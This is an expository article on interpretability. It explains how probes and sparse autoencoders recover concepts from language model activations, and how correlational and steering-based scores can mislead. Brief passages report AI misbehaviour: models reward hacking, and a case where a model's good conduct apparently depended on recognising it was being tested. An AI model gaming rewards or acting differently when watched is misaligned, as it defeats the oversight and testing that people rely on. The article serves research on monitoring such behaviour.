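# Correlational and Interventional Tests of Concept Recovery in Language Model Activations

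## What does it mean to recover a concept from a model's activations?

Interpretability research tries to explain what happens inside a trained machine learning model. For language models, much of this work involves finding which of the model's internal numbers reflect a given property of the text. When a model processes the sentence "The question was answered", for example, some of these numbers presumably reflect the past tense and the passive voice. Researchers have several methods for finding them and two kinds of score for judging the result. A correlational score measures how closely an internal quantity varies with a property of the text while the model runs undisturbed. An interventional score measures what happens when someone changes that quantity. A method can do well on one score and poorly on the other, so it matters which score supports a claim that the method "found" a concept.

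### Activations and concepts

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a list of numbers for each token, often a thousand or more, called an activation vector. Activations hold a great deal of information about the model's computations, but people can't understand them by reading the raw numbers. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) calls them "opaque to a human reader". Training, rather than an engineer, determines how the numbers represent information, and nothing forces that representation to be convenient for people.

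A concept is a labelled property of a text, such as its tense, topic or tone. The labels come from people or from the procedure that produced the text, not from the model. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) wrote a grammar that generates sentences and labels each one for voice, tense, sentiment and domain. For example, "The brilliant scientist celebrates the remarkable findings" is labelled active, present, positive and science. Each sentence is generated from its labels, so the labels are correct by construction, which is not guaranteed for ordinary text.

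Treating such labels as the truth to be recovered is a convention that can mislead. For example, a model might have one internal quantity for praise of people and another for good news. A method that found both would then seem to have failed to find "positive sentiment". Researchers still need labels of some kind to check a method against.

### Why one neuron is rarely enough

The obvious place to look for a concept is a single neuron, which is one number in the model's activations. Early studies did find neurons that matched recognisable things, as Tigges, Kowal and colleagues recount in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026). Researchers later found polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated things. The most famous, in an image model, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation has been superposition, in which a network with more concepts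 to represent than neurons gives each concept a direction in activation space instead of its own neuron, and these directions overlap.

For example, suppose an activation has only two numbers but must store three concepts. Let past tense be the direction (1, 0), positive sentiment (−0.5, 0.87) and passive voice (−0.5, −0.87), so that the directions are 120 degrees apart. The first number changes with all three concepts, so that number alone isn't enough to tell which are present. A text with just one of the properties is still easy to decode, because its activation matches only one direction. Decoding breaks down when the concepts occur together. If a text has all three, their directions add up to (0, 0), the same activation as a text with none. Superposition therefore suits concepts that are sparse, meaning that few of them are present in any one text.

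Overlap between concepts' directions is one way a neuron can become polysemantic. The Alignment Forum post *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* lists three others. The simplest is a rotation, where the model has more than enough dimensions to give each concept a completely separate direction, but those directions don't line up with individual neurons.

In 2026 several researchers argued that the field had given up on neurons too early. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, offers the working hypothesis that the famous early examples were misread, and estimates from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B that in roughly 90 percent of cases one end of a neuron's range has one main role. Tigges and colleagues, working with a related model, report that most neurons have either a single role or one that far outweighs the rest. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron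 Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, examined both what makes a neuron fire and what it adds to the model's output. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires on prompts about two apparently unrelated subjects, the password cracker John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, but in both cases it adds the name John to the output.

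These findings deserve weight, but the neurons they concern are the hidden units of the MLP, a small network inside each layer. Mueller and colleagues use "neuron" to mean a single coordinate of the activation that a whole layer outputs. Those coordinates may not be interpretable even if the hidden units are, because each hidden unit adds an entire vector to the activation and so can change many coordinates at once.

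### Three ways to get features

If single coordinates are hard to interpret, researchers can apply a featurizer, which is any map from an activation to a list of features. They hope that each feature will match one concept.

The trivial featurizer, called the neuron baseline, leaves the activation unchanged. Its features are the model's own coordinates, $\mathbf{f} = \mathbf{x}$, where $\mathbf{x}$ is the activation and $\mathbf{f}$ is the list of features. It needs no training, and another method is an improvement only if it outperforms this baseline.

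A linear probe is a small classifier that learns from labelled examples. For past tense, it multiplies each number in the activation by a weight and adds the results up:

$$\ell = \mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{x} + b$$

Training adjusts the weights $\mathbf{w}$ and the constant $b$ until the logit $\ell$ is high for past-tense sentences and low for others. The logit then serves as the feature. Mueller and colleagues train a separate probe for each value of each concept, such as one for negative sentiment and another for positive sentiment. Probes take little compute to train, but they can find only concepts that someone has labeled.

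*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a wave of studies between 2016 and 2019 that used probes to look for syntactic categories, semantic roles or sentence length in a layer's activations, and very often found them. The survey rightly cautions against concluding too much from the presence of information in a network, since a probe can pick up a by-product that the rest of the model never uses.

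A sparse autoencoder (SAE) does without labels. It is a second, smaller-purpose network that rewrites each activation as a handful of active features out of a very large number, and then tries to rebuild the activation from them. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives the usual form. With ReLU, the function that keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero, the encoder and decoder are

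$$\mathbf{f} = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}})$$

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = W_{\text{dec}}\,\mathbf{f} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}$$

If the activation has $n$ numbers, $\mathbf{f}$ has $m$ of them, with $m$ much larger than $n$. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is a direction in activation space that belongs to one feature, and the rebuilt activation $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ is a weighted sum of the directions whose features are active. Training minimises

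$$\mathcal{L} = \mathrm{MSE}(\mathbf{x}, \hat{\mathbf{x}}) + \lambda \lVert \mathbf{f} \rVert_1$$

The first term, the mean squared error, penalizes poor reconstruction. The second term adds up the sizes of all the features, which penalizes using many at once. The number $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms.

In the toy case above, an SAE could use the three concept directions as the rows of its encoder and the columns of its decoder, with both constants at zero. For the activation (1, 0), the encoder computes 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and ReLU sets the negative values to zero, so only the past-tense feature is on. A text that is both past and positive has the activation (0.5, 0.87), which gives feature values of 0.5, 0.5 and 0. The correct two features are on, but at half the strength they should have. So even an SAE with the correct directions can get the strength of each concept wrong.

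Nothing in the loss refers to tense or sentiment. Whether any feature matches a concept is something researchers must check afterwards, and the design of the SAE affects the answer. Four variants matter for the comparisons to come:

- A Top-K SAE keeps the $k$ largest features for each activation and sets all others to zero.
- A JumpReLU SAE gives each feature a learned threshold and sets the feature to zero whenever it falls below.
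- SpADE measures the distance from the activation to a set of learned reference points and switches on only the features whose points lie nearest, which lets it capture groups that no straight boundary separates.
- A sparse shift autoencoder, which Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues introduced in *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (2026), learns from the differences between the activations of two texts instead of from single activations.

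The choice involves a tradeoff between sparsity and explained variance. On the small model Pythia-70M, the ReLU SAEs that Mueller and colleagues trained explained about 99.7 percent of the variance in the activations but left only 54 to 59 percent of their features at zero. The Top-K SAEs left 97.6 percent at zero but explained about 94 percent of the variance.

### Tracking a concept and changing it

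Suppose a search finds a feature that is high for past-tense sentences and low for the rest. The feature evidently tracks past tense in the texts that were searched. But the search doesn't show whether changing the feature would change the tense of what the model writes and leave everything else the same.

A feature in a model's activations can reliably predict the text the model produces even if changing the feature would not change the text. Similarly, a barometer's needle falls before a storm because the needle and the storm both depend on air pressure. A sailor can use the needle to predict the storm, but pushing it back up won't prevent the storm.

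A feature can also fail by changing other concepts along with its target. Setting the past-tense feature high, for example, might put the verbs in the past tense but also make the text gloomier. An interventional test therefore has to measure the effect on other concepts as well as the target. Correlational scores such as the mean correlation coefficient (MCC) and the DCI-ES family, by contrast, need only the features and the labels.

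### When can a method recover the true concepts at all?

Two sets of features may fit the same activations equally well, in which case there is little reason to believe in one over the other. This is the problem of identifiability. Joshi and colleagues call a method identifiable if, given enough data, it provably recovers the true underlying factors up to some harmless ambiguity. The strength of this guarantee depends on how much ambiguity counts as harmless, and two standards are common.

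Under the stricter grade, a method recovers the concepts up to reordering and rescaling. Tense may be feature 7 instead of feature 1, and its values may range from 0 to 10 instead of 0 to 1, but each concept has its own feature.

The looser grade allows the features to be any invertible linear mix of the concepts. Let $t$ stand for tense and $v$ for voice, and suppose the features are $f_1 = t + v$ and $f_2 = t - v$. Half the sum of the features gives back tense, half their difference gives back voice, and a linear probe on the features would classify both perfectly. But raising $f_1$ by 2 while leaving $f_2$ alone raises both tense and voice by 1. The looser grade is therefore good enough for reading off concepts, but not for changing one concept through one feature.

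Unsupervised methods do not guarantee either grade of recovery. In the best-known result, from *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2019), Locatello and colleagues proved that for any set of independent factors, infinitely many other sets would produce exactly the same distribution of data. Each factor in these other sets mixes all the original ones. Without further assumptions, no amount of unlabelled data can therefore identify the true factors.

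SAEs also assume sparsity, but in general this is not enough to make their features identifiable. In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) construct a set of feature directions for which any encoder has an alternative that reconstructs the activations equally well but activates different features on some inputs. Even knowing these directions exactly would not settle which features are present. In practice, two SAEs trained on the same data may learn different features. The paper's conditions for near-identifiability include that directions used together are nearly orthogonal and that features occur in sufficiently varied combinations. Its standard is agreement between training runs. If two runs disagree, at least one must be wrong, but their agreement is weaker than agreement with the truth, since both could learn the same features without matching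 any concept of interest.

Another solution is the sparse shift autoencoder, which models the differences between the activations of paired texts. In Joshi and colleagues' example, "pretty pink round matte frame" and "ugly grey round metallic frame", each text involves five concepts but only three change. Using differences therefore reduces the problem from all the concepts a model may represent to the ones that vary within pairs. If activations encode concepts linearly, and the varying concepts are few enough and shift in enough different ways, then good reconstruction alone recovers the shifts up to an invertible linear mix. Limiting the number of active features achieves the stricter grade of recovery, because a mixed representation would need more active features, on average, to describe the same changes. The proof also needs pairs in which concepts change separately, since tense and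 voice, for example, could not be told apart if they always shifted together.

### Who needs which answer

Monitoring a model requires detecting a concept, and a correlation is enough for that if it continues to hold under new conditions. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the AI company Anthropic has become more concerned about monitors that read only a model's outputs and written reasoning, because newer models do more of their problem-solving without writing it down. One response is to monitor activations. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) describes probes that do this for reward hacking, in which a model games its task to collect the reward.

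Steering, which means changing a feature or adding a direction to the activations while the model runs, requires control. The forum review *Balancing rigor and utility* describes a case in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 had shown misaligned behaviour in 0 percent of test cases. When researchers subtracted a direction associated with awareness of being under evaluation from its activations, the figure rose to 8 percent. The increase suggests that the model had behaved well because it recognised the test, but this inference requires that the subtraction removed evaluation awareness and little else. If the direction also carried some of the model's general caution, the loss of that caution would account for part of the 8 percent.

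## How do correlation-based scores work, and when are they wrong?

A researcher computes a correlational score by running the language model on a set of labelled texts, recording the value of every feature on every text, and comparing only those values with the concept labels. Several such scores are in common use, and each can be badly wrong. A score can be close to 1 even when the features mix concepts, or far below 1 even when they fully represent every concept.

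### The mean correlation coefficient

The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) comes from research on recovering the separate sources of mixed signals. Joshi and colleagues, in the paper on sparse shift autoencoders, credit it to Hyvärinen and Morioka in 2016. It takes three steps:

1. Correlate every feature with every concept across the texts, ignoring the sign. The usual choice is the Pearson correlation, which is 1 when the feature is a straight-line function of the concept and 0 when the two have no linear relationship.
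2. For each concept, take the feature with the highest correlation.
3. Average those highest correlations over all the concepts.

For concepts $z_1, \dots, z_K$ and features $f_1, \dots, f_L$, this is

$$\mathrm{MCC} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K} \max_i \,\lvert \mathrm{corr}(f_i, z_j) \rvert$$

Some concepts have more than two values. Mueller and colleagues turn each value of sentiment into its own yes-or-no label (positive or not, neutral or not, negative or not), average the correlations within the concept, and then average across concepts.

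There are two versions of the second step. Mueller and colleagues look for the best feature separately for each concept, so one feature can count twice. The older version pairs features with concepts one to one and keeps the pairing with the highest total. Suppose two features have these correlations:

| | Tense | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Feature 2 | 0.6 | 0.1 |

Feature 1 is the best match for both concepts, so separate matching gives an MCC of 0.65. One-to-one matching assigns feature 2 to tense and feature 1 to sentiment, for an MCC of 0.60. The difference matters little when the concepts are uncorrelated. The squares of one feature's correlations with uncorrelated concepts add up to at most 1, so no feature can correlate above 0.71 with two of them.

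An MCC of 1 means that every concept has its own feature, up to order and scale, which is the stricter grade of recovery. Lower values are harder to interpret. If tense and voice are uncorrelated and vary equally, the mixed features $f_1 = t + v$ and $f_2 = t - v$ from the discussion of identifiability each have a correlation of magnitude 0.71 with each concept. The MCC is therefore 0.71, even though neither feature isolates either concept. With four concepts mixed evenly, it would be 0.5. $R^2$ is the share of the variation in the concepts that a regression on all the features explains. It equals 1 in both cases because a regression can undo the mixing, so it tests only for the looser grade of recovery.

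The same calculation can compare two training runs instead of comparing features with labels. *ICE-BeeM* (2020), which introduced an identifiable method for learning image representations, used it this way on models trained from 20 different random starting points. A high MCC between runs shows only that the method produces consistent results.

The abbreviation "MCC" can also be confusing. In Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, and in the concept-recovery benchmark *MAxBench* (2026), it stands for the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is the Pearson correlation between two yes-or-no variables. It therefore describes one feature and one concept, with no averaging over concepts. To select features, MAxBench turns each SAE feature into a yes-or-no variable at nine thresholds, keeps the best of the nine coefficients, and takes the 16 features with the highest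 values.

### Disentanglement, completeness, informativeness and explicitness

A low MCC can mean that the concept is missing from the features, spread over many of them, or mixed with other concepts. *DCI-ES* (Eastwood, Nicolicioiu et al., 2022) defines a family of scores that distinguish these cases.

The first two scores start from an importance matrix $R$. A researcher trains a classifier to predict each concept from all the features together, then works out how much each feature contributed. The entry $R_{ij}$ is feature $i$'s share in predicting concept $j$, and the shares for one concept add up to 1. For example, suppose that concept A depends equally on features 1 and 2, and concept B depends only on feature 3:

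| | Concept A | Concept B |
|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Feature 2 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Feature 3 | 0 | 1 |

Disentanglement looks along each row to see whether a feature serves one concept or several. Divide the row by its sum, so that $P_{ij} = R_{ij} / \sum_k R_{ik}$, and compute

$$D_i = 1 + \sum_{j=1}^{K} P_{ij} \log_K P_{ij}$$

where a term with $P_{ij} = 0$ counts as zero. The logarithm's base is the number of concepts, here 2. With that base, a feature that matters equally to all the concepts gets exactly 0 and a feature that matters to only one gets 1. In the example all three features get 1. The overall score $D$ is an average that gives more weight to the more important features.

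Completeness looks down each column to see whether a concept depends on one feature or several:

$$C_j = 1 + \sum_{i=1}^{L} R_{ij} \log_L R_{ij}$$

Here the base is the number of features, 3. Concept A gets $1 - \log_3 2 \approx 0.37$ and concept B gets 1, for an average of 0.68. So in this matrix the features are perfectly disentangled, but concept A is split across features.

The logarithm bases and the division by the row sum are easy to leave out, but the scores are wrong without them. Without the division, features 1 and 2 would each get a disentanglement of 0.5. With natural logarithms, a concept spread evenly over all three features would get a completeness of −0.10.

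The base also makes completeness hard to compare between featurizers of different sizes. A concept split evenly over two features scores 0.37 if there are three features in total, but 0.93 if there are 16,384. In an SAE of that size, a concept split evenly over ten features would still score 0.76. A low completeness for a large SAE therefore means the classifier's importance weights are spread over very many features.

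Informativeness is 1 minus the classifier's prediction error. It is high whenever the features contain the concept, in whatever form.

Explicitness measures how powerful a classifier has to be to extract the concept. A researcher trains a series of classifiers with increasing capacity, such as decision trees of increasing depth, and plots each one's error on held-out data. The score compares the area under this curve, measured down to its lowest point, with the area under a straight-line decline:

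$$E_j = 1 - \frac{\text{area under the curve}}{\tfrac{1}{2}\,(\kappa_T - \kappa_1)\,(\ell^{b} - \ell^{*})}$$

Here $\kappa_1$ and $\kappa_T$ are the smallest and largest capacities, $\ell^{b}$ is the error from guessing and $\ell^{*}$ is the lowest possible error. Suppose classifiers with capacities 1, 2 and 3 have errors of 0.5, 0.1 and 0, and guessing has an error of 0.5. The area under the curve is 0.35 and the area under the straight line is 0.5, so explicitness is 0.3. If the smallest classifier had reached the lowest possible error, explicitness would be 1. If the error fell slowly at first and quickly later, explicitness would be negative.

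High explicitness is only meaningful when informativeness is also high. When the features are pure noise, extra capacity doesn't help, so the area is zero and explicitness is 1.

Eastwood and colleagues tried the scores on photographs of a robotic arm, labelled with seven properties such as the colour of the object and the height of the camera. With neural networks as the classifiers, they got these results:

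| Features | D | C | I | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True labels plus slight noise | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| True labels, linearly mixed | 0.13 | 0.22 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Raw pixels | 0.22 | 0.16 | 0.99 | 0.82 |

A linear classifier can recover all the original information from the mixed labels, but every feature helps predict every property. The scores also depend on the choice of classifier. With random forests, which combine many decision trees, the explicitness of the mixed labels dropped to 0.72. A tree splits on one feature at a time, so it needs many splits to undo a mixture that a linear classifier undoes at once.

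### How many features does a concept need?

A $k$-sparse probe is a linear probe that uses at most $k$ features. Gurnee and colleagues proposed it for finding the neurons that track a property of the text, and it works equally well on SAE features. With $k = 1$, the score measures how well the single best neuron predicts the property. As $k$ grows, the score rises until extra features stop helping.

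Choosing the features is difficult because there are about $3 \times 10^{20}$ ways to choose 10 numbers out of an activation of 512, so researchers use shortcuts. One is to take the $k$ features whose average value differs most between texts with the concept and texts without it. Another is to train an ordinary probe with a penalty on the size of its weights, and keep the $k$ features with the largest weights. Either way, they then train a new probe on just those $k$ features and test it on held-out texts. Mueller and colleagues found that the weight penalty chose better features at small $k$, but the difference in averages generally began to choose better ones somewhere between $k = 5$ and $k = 10$.

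Gurnee and colleagues report precision, the share of flagged texts that have the concept, and recall, the share of texts with the concept that the probe flags. High recall with low precision suggests that the chosen neurons respond to something broader than the concept, or to several unrelated things. High precision with low recall suggests that they respond to something narrower, such as French nouns rather than French text in general.

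Correlation-based scores depend on which texts serve as negative examples. Suppose a researcher is looking for a neuron that responds to politicians. If the negative examples are all names of other people, a neuron that responds to anything political would score just as well. If they are random words, a neuron that responds to people in general would also score just as well.

A $k$-sparse probe shows how many features a concept needs, but not whether those features also encode other concepts. In the importance matrix above, concept A needs two features, and both matter only for A. Tense also needs two features in the example with $f_1 = t + v$ and $f_2 = t - v$, but both also encode voice. A $k$-sparse probe would improve from $k = 1$ to $k = 2$ in either case. Disentanglement distinguishes the two cases, since it is 1 for the features of concept A and 0 for the mixed ones.

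### What would perfect scores prove?

Eastwood and colleagues prove that certain combinations of perfect scores correspond to different grades of identifiability:

- If informativeness and explicitness are both 1, and the smallest classifier is linear, the features are an invertible linear mix of the concepts.
- If disentanglement, completeness and informativeness are all 1, each concept has its own feature, but the feature's scale may be stretched unevenly. It could be the cube of the concept, for instance.
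- If all four are 1, the features are the concepts themselves, up to order and sign. Differences in scale disappear because the proof standardises every variable first.

The results for single features require the importance matrix to have a zero exactly where the classifier ignores a feature. Some importance measures don't guarantee this. If a feature improves the prediction on some texts and worsens it on others, a measure based on average performance can give it zero importance even though the classifier uses it.

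The proofs for single features also assume that there are as many features as concepts, whereas an SAE may have thousands of features for a handful of labelled concepts. If disentanglement and completeness were perfect, the extra features would have zero importance to the classifier, but they might still matter. Suppose an SAE has two copies of a past-tense feature. The classifier needs only one and may ignore the other, so the scores can be perfect. But removing the first copy from the activation leaves the second in place.

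### Testing the scores on features of known quality

The proofs don't cover imperfect scores, which are the normal case. Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026), in *Who Guards the Guardians?*, studied them by experiment. They drew random values for a set of concepts and computed the features from those values with formulas they had chosen, such as one that copies each concept into its own feature or one that mixes them all. Because they used these formulas instead of training a featurizer, they knew exactly how good the features were and could attribute any misleading result to the score. Most of their tests used 5 concepts and 1,000 samples.

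They propose four properties that a good score should have:

- It shouldn't change when the concepts become more correlated with each other.
- It should fall when the features miss a concept, unless the remaining concepts already determine the missing one.
- It shouldn't change when a featurizer has more features but recovers the concepts equally well.
- It should be close to zero for features that contain no information about the concepts.

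None of the scores they tested has all four. MCC has none of them, yet 25 of the 62 papers they reviewed on causal representation learning and related methods used it, more than any other score.

The experiments cover only concepts with continuous values, like temperature. This matters for language, which also has concepts with separate categories, like tense. The causes of the failures mostly carry over to categorical concepts, but the exact numbers may not.

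#### Correlated concepts

Suppose two concepts $z_1$ and $z_2$ vary equally and have correlation $\rho$, and a featurizer mixes them slightly, so that $f_1 = z_1 + 0.5 z_2$ and $f_2 = 0.5 z_1 + z_2$. The appendix of *Who Guards the Guardians?* derives the correlation between each concept and its best feature, which here is also the MCC:

$$\mathrm{MCC} = \frac{1 + 0.5\rho}{\sqrt{1.25 + \rho}}$$

The score is 0.89 when the concepts are uncorrelated and 0.99 when their correlation is 0.9. The features are equally mixed in both cases, because raising $f_1$ by 1 while holding $f_2$ fixed still raises $z_1$ by 1.33 and lowers $z_2$ by 0.67. The score rises because two highly correlated concepts are nearly interchangeable, so any mixture of them resembles both. In the experiments, the MCC of mixed features was as high as 0.97.

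Disentanglement has the opposite fault. It dropped to nearly zero once the features were more than slightly mixed, so it couldn't distinguish moderate from severe mixing. It can also fall below 1 for perfect features. For example, if one concept is the cube of another, a flexible classifier can predict either concept from either feature, which spreads the importance over both features.

Concepts in ordinary text are often correlated. For example, reviews that praise a product also tend to recommend it. Generated text makes it easy to remove the correlation from the test set. Mueller and colleagues train some of their featurizers on sentences in which positive sentiment and science go together, but compute the MCC on sentences in which the concepts are uncorrelated. The correlation in the training data can still harm the featurizer, but it can't inflate the score. Researchers using natural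 text would have to select or reweight the texts to get the same protection.

#### Missing concepts

One-to-one matching also overstates recovery when there are fewer features than concepts, because it scores only the pairs it can form. A featurizer that recovers one concept out of ten gets an MCC of 1. Joshi and colleagues also prove that disentanglement approaches 1 here as the sample grows, because concepts that no feature predicts have no weight in the average. Informativeness does fall, however. This is less of a worry for SAEs, because their features far outnumber the labelled concepts, and an MCC that averages over every concept counts a missing one as a low correlation.

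A featurizer can lack a feature for a concept without losing information if the concepts it does recover determine the missing one. Joshi and colleagues give the example of an electrical circuit in which voltage equals current times resistance, so a featurizer that recovers current and resistance doesn't need a separate feature for voltage. Disentanglement and $R^2$ can account for this kind of redundancy when one concept alone determines another, but none of the scores accounted for it when two concepts jointly determined a third.

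#### More features than concepts

SAEs are designed to have many features, and this distorts the scores in both directions.

Joshi and colleagues mixed five concepts linearly into a growing number of features. The disentanglement score was about 0.42 with 1.5 times as many features as concepts, and about 0.80 with ten times as many, even though every feature was still a mixture. This is probably because, among many mixtures, some happen to be dominated by one concept. The classifier can rely on those and ignore the rest, which makes the features look less mixed in the importance matrix than they are.

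Eastwood and colleagues found something similar with photographs. With random forests as the classifiers, the raw pixels got a disentanglement score of 0.84, while a β-VAE, a neural network whose training encourages separate features for separate properties, got only 0.39. There are thousands of pixel values for seven properties, and a single pixel is not a disentangled representation of an object's colour. But with neural networks as the classifiers, the pixels got 0.22, so the inflation depends heavily on how researchers measure importance.

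An SAE with 16,384 features, evaluated on four labelled concepts, has about 4,000 features per concept, far more than Joshi and colleagues tested. A high disentanglement score is therefore weak evidence that an SAE's features are separate, at least without a comparison to an equal number of deliberately mixed features.

MCC can also understate how well concepts are recovered. Joshi and colleagues encoded each concept in several features that determine it only jointly, as when an angle is stored as its sine and cosine. The features always contained every concept in full, but as the number of features per concept rose from 2 to 10, MCC fell from about 0.85 to about 0.65, while disentanglement stayed near 1.

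The same thing happens with yes-or-no concepts. Suppose half of all sentences are in the past tense, and an SAE has two past-tense features, one that fires on active sentences and one that fires on passive sentences. If each covers half of the past-tense sentences and never fires on others, each feature's correlation with past tense is 0.58. With ten such features, each covering a tenth, the correlation is only 0.23, even though a 10-sparse probe using them together would detect past tense perfectly. The low score is misleading as a measure of how well the features together detect past tense, but it is a good reason to doubt that a single feature could control it.

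#### Pure noise

*Who Guards the Guardians?* reports an MCC of 0.83 for features that were random numbers, unrelated to any concept, when there were half as many features as samples.

The cause is the search for the best match. Over $n$ samples, the correlation between two unrelated variables is rarely exactly zero. It varies around zero with a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt{n}$. MCC takes the largest of $m$ such correlations for each concept, where $m$ is the number of features, and the largest of many random values can be far from zero. Its expected size is approximately

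$$\sqrt{\frac{2 \log m}{n}}$$

with the natural logarithm. Averaging over concepts doesn't help, since every concept's best match is inflated by about the same amount.

Joshi and colleagues conclude that MCC is unreliable once the number of features exceeds a tenth of the number of samples. An evaluation with 16,384 features and 1,007 samples is far past that limit, with 16 times as many features as samples, yet the formula predicts an MCC of only 0.14 for noise. An MCC of 0.2 would therefore be unimpressive, but 0.83 is far above the level expected from noise.

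The difference comes from sample size. The appendix lists predicted values for four ratios of features to samples, and those values fit the formula only if there were 10 features. The 0.83, at a ratio of one half, was therefore for 10 features and 20 samples. The number of features enters the formula only through its logarithm, so doubling both features and samples lowers the expected MCC of noise even though the ratio stays the same.

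Even for 20 samples, 0.83 is surprisingly high. The formula predicts 0.48, and a direct estimate for one-to-one matching between 10 features and 10 concepts gives roughly 0.4. Joshi and colleagues attribute the gap to the formula's inaccuracy in small samples. It could also arise if they computed the MCC on only the four samples (a fifth of the total) that they set aside for testing $R^2$ and the DCI scores. With four samples, a correlation of any size between 0 and 1 is about equally likely, and the best matches would average about 0.85. This is a guess, since the paper describes the split only for scores that need a trained predictor.

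Correlation scores are less reliable for rare features and rare concepts. If a feature fires on three texts and a concept occurs in five, one or two coincidences can produce a large correlation. In *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026), the twelve SAE features that first looked most selective were tied to tokens that occurred only 3 to 29 times in the held-out text. The paper's revised procedure considers only concepts that occur at least 60 times.

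#### Choosing on one dataset and scoring on another

Most of the inflation from noise disappears if researchers choose the best feature on one set of texts and measure its correlation on another. A noise feature scores highest on the first set because its random correlation with the concept happens to be the largest of thousands. On the second set, its correlation is a single random value around zero.

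When computing MCC, Mueller and colleagues choose each concept's feature on training data, drawn from a set of 382,459 sentences, and measure the correlation on 1,007 separate test sentences. For a noise feature, the typical test correlation would be about 0.03, compared with 0.14 if they had also chosen the feature on the test sentences. Experiments by Joshi and colleagues also support using separate data for evaluation. $R^2$ stayed near zero for noise at every combination of sizes they tried. They attribute this to fitting the regression on some samples and evaluating it on others.

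The protection fails if anyone makes further choices after seeing the test results, such as which layer to report. *Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026), a study of how a language model represents demographic identity, chose among 1,089 candidate locations inside the model. Its safeguards included choosing locations with three prompt templates and scoring them with a fourth. It also used a permutation test, which shuffles the labels many times and records the best score among all 1,089 locations each time. The score with the real labels has to beat these best scores, so the test accounts for the search.

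Joshi and colleagues also recommend computing every score on random features, keeping the numbers of features, samples and concepts the same. Mueller and colleagues use an SAE with random weights, which is a stricter baseline because its features are still computed from the model's activations and can therefore carry information about the concepts.

New texts help only with errors that come from chance. If two concepts are also correlated in the new texts, the MCC of mixed features stays too high however many texts there are. New texts also don't fix the inflated disentanglement of large featurizers or the low MCC of split concepts.

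## How does a steering-based test measure whether a concept can be changed on its own?

A steering-based test changes one feature while the language model runs and measures what happens to every labelled concept, including those the feature isn't supposed to affect. Mueller and colleagues built such a test for the sentences they had labelled for voice, tense, sentiment and domain. Its three scores are feature selectivity, concept independence and disjointness.

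### Steering one feature

The first step is to choose a feature to represent a concept such as past tense. Mueller and colleagues chose the feature most correlated with the concept, the same one that counts towards the MCC. They repeated the test with features chosen by their estimated effect on the model. To estimate a feature's effect, they calculated how quickly a probe's logit at the end of the model changes as the feature changes, multiplied that rate by the feature's current value, and averaged over texts.

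The model then processes a sentence up to the layer where the SAE sits, which is the middle layer for most of the SAEs they tested. The encoder turns the activation $\mathbf{x}$ into features $\mathbf{f}$. The researchers set feature $i$ to a fixed multiple $\alpha$ of $m_i$, the highest value it reached on the training sentences, and leave the other features as they were. The decoder turns the edited list back into an activation, and they add a correction $\boldsymbol{\epsilon}$:

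$$\tilde{\mathbf{x}} = \mathrm{Dec}\big(\mathbf{f}\ \text{with}\ f_i = \alpha\, m_i\big) + \boldsymbol{\epsilon}, \qquad \boldsymbol{\epsilon} = \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}$$

In the main experiments $\alpha$ is 5, so the feature ends up at five times its highest normal value.

The correction is the SAE's reconstruction error, the part of the original activation that the SAE fails to rebuild. Without it, the model would receive an activation changed by both the edit and the reconstruction error, and either could cause a change in behaviour. The error can be large. On Gemma-2-2B, the Top-K SAEs explained only about 78 percent of the variance in the activations.

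The earlier toy example shows what the correction does. For a text that is both past tense and positive, the SAE turned on the right two features at half strength, so it rebuilds the activation (0.5, 0.87) as (0.25, 0.435), leaving an error of (0.25, 0.435). The past-tense feature never exceeds 1 on texts with a single property, so suppose its maximum is 1 and the researchers set it to 5. The decoder then produces (4.75, 0.435). Without the correction, the model would continue from an activation whose second number, which separates positive from passive texts, is half its original size, even though nobody edited it. Adding the error gives (5, 0.87), which differs from the original activation only in the first number.

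The same thing happens with any SAE whose decoder is linear. The reconstruction cancels out, which leaves

$$\tilde{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{x} + (\alpha\, m_i - f_i)\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

where $\mathbf{d}_i$ is the feature's direction, a column of the decoder matrix. So steering an SAE feature amounts to adding a multiple of one direction to the activation. If the feature is currently between zero and its maximum, then with $\alpha = 5$ the multiple is between four and five times that maximum.

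*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) uses the same correction in a study of which SAE features Gemma-2-2B relies on for particular tasks. It computes the error on the unedited input and holds it fixed during edits. The model with SAEs inserted then gives exactly the same output as the original when nothing is edited, so any difference in output is due to the edit.

### Reading the effect

After the edit, the model's remaining layers run as usual. Mueller and colleagues then apply one probe per concept to the activation at the final layer. Each probe outputs one logit for each value of its concept, such as positive, neutral and negative for sentiment. They chose the final layer because it is a better guide to what the model is likely to write than the middle layer, which may mostly reflect the text the model has read.

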